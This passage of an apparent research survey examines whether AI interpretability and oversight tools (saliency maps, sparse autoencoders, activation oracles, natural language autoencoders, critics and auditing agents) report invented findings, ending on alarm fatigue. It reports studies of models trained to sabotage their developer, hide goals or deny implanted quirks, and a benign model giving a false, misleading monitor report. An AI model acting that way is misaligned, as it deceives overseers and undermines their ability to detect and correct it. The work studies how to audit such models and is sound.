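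The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel, and Grad-CAM. Guided Backprop, which removes negative signals as it works back through the network, failed because its maps did not change no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps, also failed.

The Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, and its absolute values stayed correlated with those of the original map. But when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Displaying only absolute values therefore discards the signs, which were the part of the map that depended on training.

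The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. The paper shows why with a tiny network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nearby filter positions gave a positive result. These positions all behave alike in a plain stretch of sky, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge, some give positive results and others don't, so the gradient changes and the edge stands out even when the filter's weights are random. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies the image by a set of numbers, and the result is a noisy copy of the image even when those numbers are random.

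However, a map that stays the same for a trained and a random network is not necessarily wrong. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one may well do so too. A good method could therefore produce similar maps for both. The task confounds the comparison because it affects both what the network learns and what the test images contain.

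Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different things than a random one. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one. Guided Backprop also passed the check when the task was to recognize either a digit or a shape added beside it, and when it was to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. The evidence is a set of example maps, but for the two-object tasks Yona and Greenfeld knew which object the map should highlight. They conclude that the check, when done carefully, may be too weak to show which methods are better.

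Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with the scoring as well. The check rewards maps that change when the network does, so a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score. They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same. For example, if a network's lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it, so the lake should be dark on the map both before and after the upper layers are randomized. In a network whose connections can bypass a layer, randomizing some of the layers left the outputs correlated with the originals, so the maps should have stayed similar too.

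They also compared the methods on a different test, which blurs parts of the image and checks whether a map highlights the regions that affect the network's answer. Guided Backprop did substantially better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another method that works backwards through the network.

The argument about lower layers is weaker when every layer is random, and Guided Backprop's maps still had not changed at that stage in the 2018 experiments. Both groups of critics dispute whether the check can rank methods or rule one out, but neither defends maps that don't depend on the model. If a tool fails the check, its developer should try it on a task where trained and random networks ought to differ before abandoning it. Passing is only weak evidence that a tool works, because noise also passes.

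### A watermark that lights up whether or not it matters

Heat maps owe part of their reputation to a 2019 discovery by Lapuschkin and colleagues. They used LRP to examine a network that distinguished horses from cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. Because the watermark was more common in one class, they concluded that the network was using it as a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a map would highlight a watermark regardless of whether the network used it.

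Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and made three versions of the set. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 classifiers on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows how often a classifier would rate a randomly chosen dog as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat, where 0.50 is guessing.

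| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The classifiers in the first row had learned to use the watermark, because their performance dropped when it stopped being a clue. Those in the second row did not rely on it in this way. An attribution map that reveals what a model has learned should show this difference.

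Clark and colleagues tried five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, on every test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was typically about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, however they had trained the classifier. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge filter with no access to the classifier produced similar pictures.

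A reviewer who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the classifier relied on it. Testing the classifier on images where the watermark was no longer a clue would be much more useful, since its score on those images fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

Training did make some difference to the maps. When Clark and colleagues included the classifiers that had never seen a watermark, the type of training explained between 8% and 31% of the variation. But the maps for these classifiers gave the watermark more importance than any others did, although the classifiers could not have learned to use it as a clue. The watermark's novelty therefore seems to have had some effect, which would make a reviewer more likely to suspect the wrong classifier.

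Some of the highlights may also mark useful features that have no statistical link to the answer, which statisticians call suppressors. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. Including the patient's sex as an input can make a model's diagnosis more accurate, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. Wilming and colleagues found that most of the attribution methods they tested could not distinguish suppressors from features related to the answer.

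In the same way, a classifier trained with uninformative watermarks might use the watermark's pixels to infer what is underneath. Highlighting the watermark would then be correct about the model, but a reviewer would be wrong to take it as evidence of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues considered this explanation. If it were the main one, the watermark should have had more importance in these classifiers than in those trained without watermarks, but it had less.

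Another experiment suggests that the maps often follow the raw pixel values. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The images contained the same information, and the classifiers performed about as well as before. But when the watermark was present, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave its area less importance, and so did Integrated Gradients for two of the three types of training. The other two methods still gave the area more importance, which suggests that they respond mainly to edges.

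These results come from one standard type of image network and from attribution methods at their default settings. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so signed maps might separate the classifiers better, given how Integrated Gradients behaved in the 2018 experiments. They also did not measure how much importance the cats and dogs received, which could have been as high as the watermark's.

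### Readable features in random language models

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem through the text labels given to their features. An AI model usually writes each label after reading passages that activate the feature. A model then uses the label to predict where the feature is active in other passages, and the label scores well if the predictions are accurate.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of models for which the original, untrained weights are also public, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of five versions:

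- the trained model
- the same model before training
- a model with all its trained weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- a model with random weights but the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that two uses of the same word had nothing in common

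Heap and colleagues then scored the labels of 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. If they had compared the trained version only with the control, the labelling method would have seemed to detect what the model had learned.

One feature from a model with random weights shows how this can happen. Its label described nouns referring to "tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished". In each of its three strongest examples, including one about mitochondria, the feature was active only on the word "tasks". The label predicts fairly well where the feature will be active, so it deserves a good score. But an overseer who read only the label might think the model represented some concept of duty.

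Heap and colleagues separated the versions by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. If *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ.

A feature that is active only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy tended to be low at every depth in the random models, but it rose in the later layers of the trained models, where researchers expect more abstract features. The control had high entropy throughout but poor labels, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful. The features that set the trained models apart had both high entropy and good labels, meaning that they responded to many different words with something in common. Heap and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary and don't treat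 entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

Random models can have readable features because they preserve some of the structure of their input. Suppose each input vector *x* combines a few items from a long list, so that *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is mostly zeros and each column of *D* is the direction for one item. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but not which items are present, so a sparse autoencoder may be able to recover them. Real models also contain non-linear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that a random network with such a step could preserve or even strengthen this kind of structure. They leave open how much each effect contributes to their results.

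So the "tasks" feature that the autoencoder found was a real pattern, which came from the text and from the way the model represents words. But a good score is not evidence that the model had learned a concept. Heap and colleagues claim only that an average score cannot show whether autoencoders find more in trained models than in untrained ones.

Other experiments have distinguished trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues (2023) did this using automatic interpretability scores on single-layer models. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, random versions of small models also scored relatively poorly. They also cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, whose autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because a word such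 as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that comes close to a null result on untrained models. It looks for features directly in a language model's activations, without an autoencoder. In tests on versions of three models with random weights, it found none of 175 target features in two of them and 11 in the third. A search without specified targets returned one candidate across all three, a group of unrelated words including "widely", "itched" and "installed". The tests used only one set of random weights per model, but they show that a search for features need not produce plausible ones.

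### Trained models, partly random tools

A null model can also replace part of the tool. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary trained language models but restricted how parts of the autoencoder could learn. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one fact in the model while leaving others alone.

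The size of the gap depends on the restriction. The version that came closest to full training let each feature's direction move away from its random starting point, as long as its cosine similarity to that starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. This leaves considerable room to learn, because a direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training.

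Yet even with completely fixed directions, the autoencoder could identify a concept from a single feature as well as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features. With tens of thousands to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, much as some of the salmon's voxels matched the photographs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the advantage of full training grows when the test uses five features instead of one. It also cites a test of control over a specific language task that does distinguish trained autoencoders from those with fixed random directions.

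Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. An autoencoder could therefore reproduce a model's activations well and still have no feature for the rare kind of misconduct an overseer is looking for.

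Some scores are higher for tools that have learned less. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tracked the scores in a widely used test suite while autoencoders were training. Two of the scores, at one of their settings, fell during training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Both measure what happens after someone switches off the features most closely associated with a concept. The most reliable measure Chanin tested was how well a few features can identify a concept, using 113 datasets instead of the suite's original five. It could tell very different autoencoders apart but was poor at distinguishing similar ones.

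## Do AI tools that report in words invent findings?

Sparse autoencoders describe a model's activations as a list of features, each with a number and a short label. Some newer tools describe the activations in sentences instead. Other tools read a model's answers or code and write criticisms, and auditing agents question a model and report any hidden behaviour they find. The tools that write these descriptions, criticisms and reports are all language models, so they can write a fluent finding even when there is nothing to find.

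The risk is probably greatest when the request assumes that something is there. If someone asks "What is the secret word?" about a model with no secret, the only correct reply is that there isn't one. A tool that never had to give this reply in training may name a word instead.

### How an activation oracle produces an answer

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one from a copy of the model they want to study (the target). The target reads a prompt, and they record its activations at one layer as a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's processing, software adds each recorded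 vector *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. The oracle then writes its answer one token at a time, as a chatbot would.

The formula keeps the direction of *v* but rescales it to the length of *h*. This lets the oracle accept vectors from many sources without a separate adjustment for each. But it also makes a faint signal as strong as a strong one, as rescaling a heat map does. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). If the fine-tuning had changed almost nothing, the formula would still enlarge the tiny difference to full size, and the oracle would describe it.

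The training also encourages the oracle to answer, because each of its roughly one million examples has an answer. In these examples, the oracle answers questions about a model's instructions, answers yes/no questions about a text, or gives the words just before or after the recorded activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not train the oracle to express uncertainty, and they warn that it "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

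Oracles do find real information. In a game called Taboo, researchers fine-tune a target model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word does not appear in the text, so the oracle has to get it from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. An overseer would still need a way to tell which fifth of its answers were correct.

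### Which of an oracle's answers deserve trust?

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence. They used the same game with four oracles, and combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle to get 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The methods were:

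- asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100
- measuring how much probability the oracle gives to the label "very high" when it must choose one of five confidence labels
- measuring how much probability the oracle gave to the answer it wrote
- asking the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and counting how often the most common answer appears
- giving the oracle the 20 possible words and measuring how much of the probability goes to the top one

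The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.50 is guessing.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
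| Scoring the listed words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether their answers were correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" for essentially every sample, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers, on average, to its wrong answers. In one pair of samples where the secret word was "blue", the stated confidence was 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer. Confidence measured by agreement among repeated samples was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

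The oracle's internal probabilities therefore contain information about its reliability that its written number does not. "Very high" was the most likely label for almost every sample, but its probability tended to be higher when the answer was correct. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that the written numbers come from chatbots' tendency to express high confidence whether or not they are right.

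Listing the possible words also made the answers more accurate. The oracles named the secret word in 22% to 43% of samples when they answered freely, and in 53% to 65% when they scored the listed words. Almost all the wrong free answers were either empty or words outside the list, such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of these cases, the oracles found the right word when they scored the list, because generic words no longer took probability away from it.

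However, the list had no "none of these" option, and every target in the experiment was hiding one of the 20 words. The results show how well confidence separates right words from wrong ones, but not what an oracle does when there is no secret. If a harmless model were discussing the weather, an oracle might give "blue" a high score only because the conversation mentions the sky.

Agreement has a related weakness, because an oracle can repeat the same mistake. In this experiment, answers copied from the prompt or the question usually had lower agreement than correct answers. That is encouraging, but again, a correct answer always existed.

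An auditor looking for an unknown objective usually can't list the possible answers. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important for auditing. They suggest checking the answers by hand, starting with the most confident. But some answers will rank highest even if the model is harmless.

An oracle can also fail to report something that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested whether training an oracle on a target's activations makes it better at reading that target, using Taboo targets with five different secret words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on targets hiding other words named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a target hiding the same word only 35%. The differences were smaller for targets that had learned to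 refuse questions about the secret.

The information had still reached the oracle. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could identify the word from the oracle's own activations even when the oracle did not name it. Bersia and Gaintseva traced the loss to the later stages of processing, where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. An oracle that never mentions a concept may therefore have learned during training not to mention it.

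### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer reads an activation *h* and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. The verbalizer's reward is

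−‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

so an explanation scores well if the reconstructor can use it to rebuild the activation. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This reward doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. The explanations are readable because the verbalizer first learns to imitate the AI model Claude's summaries of text, and a penalty later discourages it from straying far from that style. It therefore tends to produce a few tidy paragraphs with topic headings, whatever the activation contains.

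Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations often get the theme right but the details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for repeated themes.

This approach helped the researchers find a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. This led them to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

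Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how common the invented details are. They split each explanation into separate claims and had an AI judge check them against the text the target had read. In four NLAs that Anthropic released, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. For example, one text identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave the person's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then added two more invented names.

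Yet the explanations were informative. When a judge saw only the explanation and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options, it was right at least 96% of the time. An NLA can therefore convey what a text is about while getting most of the details wrong. This is dangerous for an overseer, because the accurate theme makes the invented details more believable.

More training did not fix the problem. When Lek and colleagues repeated the process on three models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Similarly, Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, found that the share of a small NLA's claims that were true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during the reward-based stage.

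Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA that started from deliberately false descriptions. After training, 99.3% of its claims were still false or nonsensical, but it accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal version. They offer two explanations. One is that a few true fragments are enough. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and earlier work found that the paragraph about that word matters most for reconstruction. The other is that the false claims vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn to decode.

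In either case, good reconstruction does not show that an explanation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstruction would be just as good, but the explanation would mislead a reader.

These error rates need careful interpretation, because a claim that the text does not support may still be true of the model. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the first line of a rhyming couplet ends in "grab it", and the explanation at that point mentions a rabbit, which has not appeared in the text. When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation and used the difference to adjust the model's activations, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. The rabbit was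 therefore probably part of the model's plan, although a judge comparing the explanation with the text might mark it as unsupported. Misreports of what the text contains, such as the names given for Jonn Hart, are still errors.

A different reward can reduce the number of invented details. Lek and colleagues' version, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards explanations that help the reconstructor remove it. The standard reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation, so an explanation can rule out some possibilities without earning more if the average stays the same. Flow-NLA rewards this too. On the three models they tested, the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted fell from 78–84% with the standard method to 61–73%, still a majority, while overall usefulness was similar.

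Denamganaï also tested whether explanations help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. He rated each reader on a scale where 0% is the score with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. An AI judge reading the NLA's explanation scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another. The same judge scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Replacing the explanation with an activation oracle's answer raised the 12% score only to 19%.

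Reading the conversation can't always replace these tools, because they are used to find what the conversation leaves out. Denamganaï therefore tested whether explanations reveal that a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer. A probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. So besides inventing details, the NLAs left out information that was present in the activations.

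Evidence is mixed on whether the tools help in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents with NLAs were better at finding the cause of one model's misbehaviour. But *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could predict the effect of prompt changes on a model's behaviour, and found that agents with tools that read activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

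### AI critics that look for faults

AI critics work from visible text, so a person can check their claims more easily. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes criticisms of code. To create training data, people inserted bugs into code and described the bugs as if they had found them during a review. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist and complained about trivial matters.

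OpenAI had CriticGPT write many critiques of the same code, each marking particular passages, and chose one using a quality score plus a bonus for the number of passages marked. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real bugs but also included more invented or trivial ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

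The wording of the request can also affect whether a tool flags harmless work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two benign models, using an AI grader to review samples of their work. When the researchers asked the grader for any flaw, however subtle, that could indicate sabotage, it flagged some of the benign models' work. When they asked for clear signs, such as destructive actions that a mistake could not explain, it flagged none of the benign models' work but still caught some of the saboteurs' work.

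The first request may not have led the grader to invent flaws. Benign models make ordinary mistakes, and any of these could be the kind of subtle flaw it was looking for. But it would be wrong to count them as evidence of sabotage. The stricter request avoids this error, but it would also miss a careful saboteur whose work looks like a series of honest mistakes.

This comparison does not show whether explicitly allowing a critic to answer "no problems found" reduces false criticism, because the two requests differ in how much evidence they require. To find out, a researcher would have to require the same amount of evidence in both requests, vary only the permitted answers, and include work known to be correct.

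### Agents that search for a hidden behaviour

Auditing agents combine many of these tools, and Anthropic built three in 2025. One looked for a goal that researchers had trained a model to hide. It succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when a further step combined the findings of many runs. Another searched broadly for worrying behaviour and found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but left people with many possibly worrying transcripts to review. The third wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named in advance. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

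*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test for agents that are not told what to look for. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigates each model and submits up to ten guesses. Another AI model then checks whether any guess describes the implanted behaviour, and does not count vague ones.

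All 56 models contain a quirk, and the agent's instructions state that "there IS a specific quirk that has been intentionally inserted". They tell the agent to keep searching even if it is certain it has found the quirk, and to finish with close to the maximum number of guesses if the evidence supports that many. These instructions make sense when every model has something to find, but they would be a poor choice for auditing a model that might be harmless.

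Some of the agent's tools are also designed on the assumption that there is something to find. One starts the model's reply and lets the model continue. An AI assistant writes these openings, and its instructions recommend breaking off at phrases such as "my real goal is to". A model with no hidden goal would also have to finish that sentence. The tool was among the three most successful, and the agent found the behaviour in 51.6% of runs with it, compared with 35.5% with ordinary conversation. But the benchmark cannot measure how often the tool would lead a model with no hidden behaviour to make a false confession.

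Another tool, which adjusts a model's activations to make its answers more honest, did produce false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the adjusted models "often admit to misalignment they do not actually have", which led the agent to follow false leads. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

The Petri tool caused a milder version of this problem. It gave the agent summaries of the 50 highest-scoring transcripts out of about 318 for each model, however low the scores were. Agents that read them asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Petri helped with some behaviours, especially deferring to users who are wrong, but overall success fell slightly to 30.9%.

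A false lead lowers the agent's score only when it causes the agent to miss a real discovery. Suppose two agents each identify the implanted behaviour in 30 of the 56 models. The first submits ten guesses for every model, and the second submits one only when it has strong evidence. They get the same score. On 100 models with no implanted behaviour, the first agent might report 1,000 problems and the second none, but the benchmark doesn't include any such models, so it can't reveal this difference.

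AuditBench's score measures only sensitivity, and without a false-alarm rate nobody can calculate how likely a reported behaviour is to be real. The benchmark has four models for each of 14 behaviours, so an agent that knew the list could submit the same ten behaviours for every model and succeed 71% of the time without examining any of the models. The best tool in the study reached 58%. The real agent does not have the list, so its successes do reflect evidence.

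Counting the wrong guesses for the 56 models would not fully solve this. The researchers did not remove the underlying model's existing quirks, so a guess that misses the implanted behaviour may still describe a real one. An agent may also behave differently when there is no strong finding to settle on. To measure invented findings, researchers need to run the agent on models that lack the behaviour and check what it reports.

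### What a blind audit reported about benign models

Treutlein and colleagues' study tested five models, two of them benign, all based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. One benign model was that version itself, and the other had further training on documents based on Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The remaining three had learned to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but had no training in evading audits. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

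The researcher identified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50%, but not at zero, for each benign model. He noted some red flags among the benign models that a real audit would follow up, most notably a transcript in which one model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. He looked for further clear examples of sabotage in these models but could not substantiate any.

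The model had given a false report, so the tool did not invent this red flag. The difficulty was deciding what the false report meant. The researcher's answer was more useful than a yes or no because it separated "probably not a saboteur" from "nothing worth checking". Still, two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An audit that wrongly judged half of all benign models to be saboteurs would clear both of these a quarter of the time.

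The automated part of the audit made the opposite error. Its summary reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, and had usually scored those transcripts correctly. But the examples were lost when the software summarized thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

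The conclusions drawn from the averages also depended on which models were compared. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the absolute scores are not meaningful, because they depend on an arbitrary and deliberately difficult set of prompts. Only one of the five models stood out from the others, but all five, including the two benign ones, scored higher for misaligned behaviour than the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had released to the public. An auditor who flagged every model that scored worse than the public version would have caught all three saboteurs but also raised two false alarms.

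## What happens to reviewers when most alerts are false?

In that audit, three of the five models were saboteurs, so an auditor who flagged all five would have been right 60% of the time. Harmful cases are rarely that common in ordinary AI use. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% flags 9 of the 10. If its false-alarm rate is 2%, it also flags about 200 of the 9,990 harmless transcripts. Only 9 of the reviewer's roughly 209 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of 4.3%.

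The general formula is

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate. When *b* is small, the result depends mostly on *f*, as the table shows for the same 10,000 transcripts.

| Tool | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 2% false-alarm rate | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
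| 100% sensitivity, 2% false-alarm rate | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| 90% sensitivity, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Marks something in every transcript | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |

Perfect sensitivity barely helps, while a much lower false-alarm rate makes about half the alerts true.

Alerts can still be worth reading when only 4.3% of them are correct. In the earlier example, reading a transcript took 10 minutes and catching a harmful one saved 500, so the break-even chance of harm was 2%. At those rates, reading the 209 alerts would take about 35 hours, and catching the 9 harmful transcripts would save 75. But this assumes the reviewer reads the two-hundredth alert as carefully as the first.

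### Alerts in hospitals

Designers of alarm systems usually accept many false alarms to miss as few critical events as possible, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains. Hospitals have decades of experience with the results. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent on-screen messages, but the audible ones still came to 187 per bed per day. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled one of six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false.

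Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death that drew press attention in 2010. The monitor had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms. US government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

An alarm can also be correct and still not matter. Of the alarms Drew and colleagues judged true, 168 were for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but 93% of these episodes were too short to need treatment. Published figures may vary so much partly because some count false alarms and others count alarms that require no action. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a recent review, cites estimates that 72% to 99% of monitor alarms require no action. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm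 management* cites research in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false. An oversight tool can have the same problem if it correctly reports that an agent deleted a file, but the user had asked the agent to delete it.

Clinicians often override prescription alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Many of these overrides were reasonable. A clinician might know, for example, that the patient had already taken the drug without harm. When researchers compared the overrides with guidelines and patients' records, they judged between 29.4% and 100% to be appropriate, depending on the study. For drug interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%. The override rate alone therefore can't show whether clinicians were right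 to override the alerts.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large healthcare system where pop-up alerts appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That averages about five seconds per alert, which is enough to dismiss a familiar warning but probably not to investigate an unfamiliar one.

However, staff do not treat all alarms alike. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms, which they can do only at the bedside, after a median of 11 seconds, compared with 132 seconds for less severe alarms about patients. Every additional 128 alarms per hour slowed the response to the most severe alarms by one second. For the less severe ones, about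 five additional alarms per hour had the same effect. The researchers could not tell which alarms were false, so they could not test whether staff respond more slowly to unreliable alarms. But the results suggest that people can keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms among many minor ones.

### Why people stop responding

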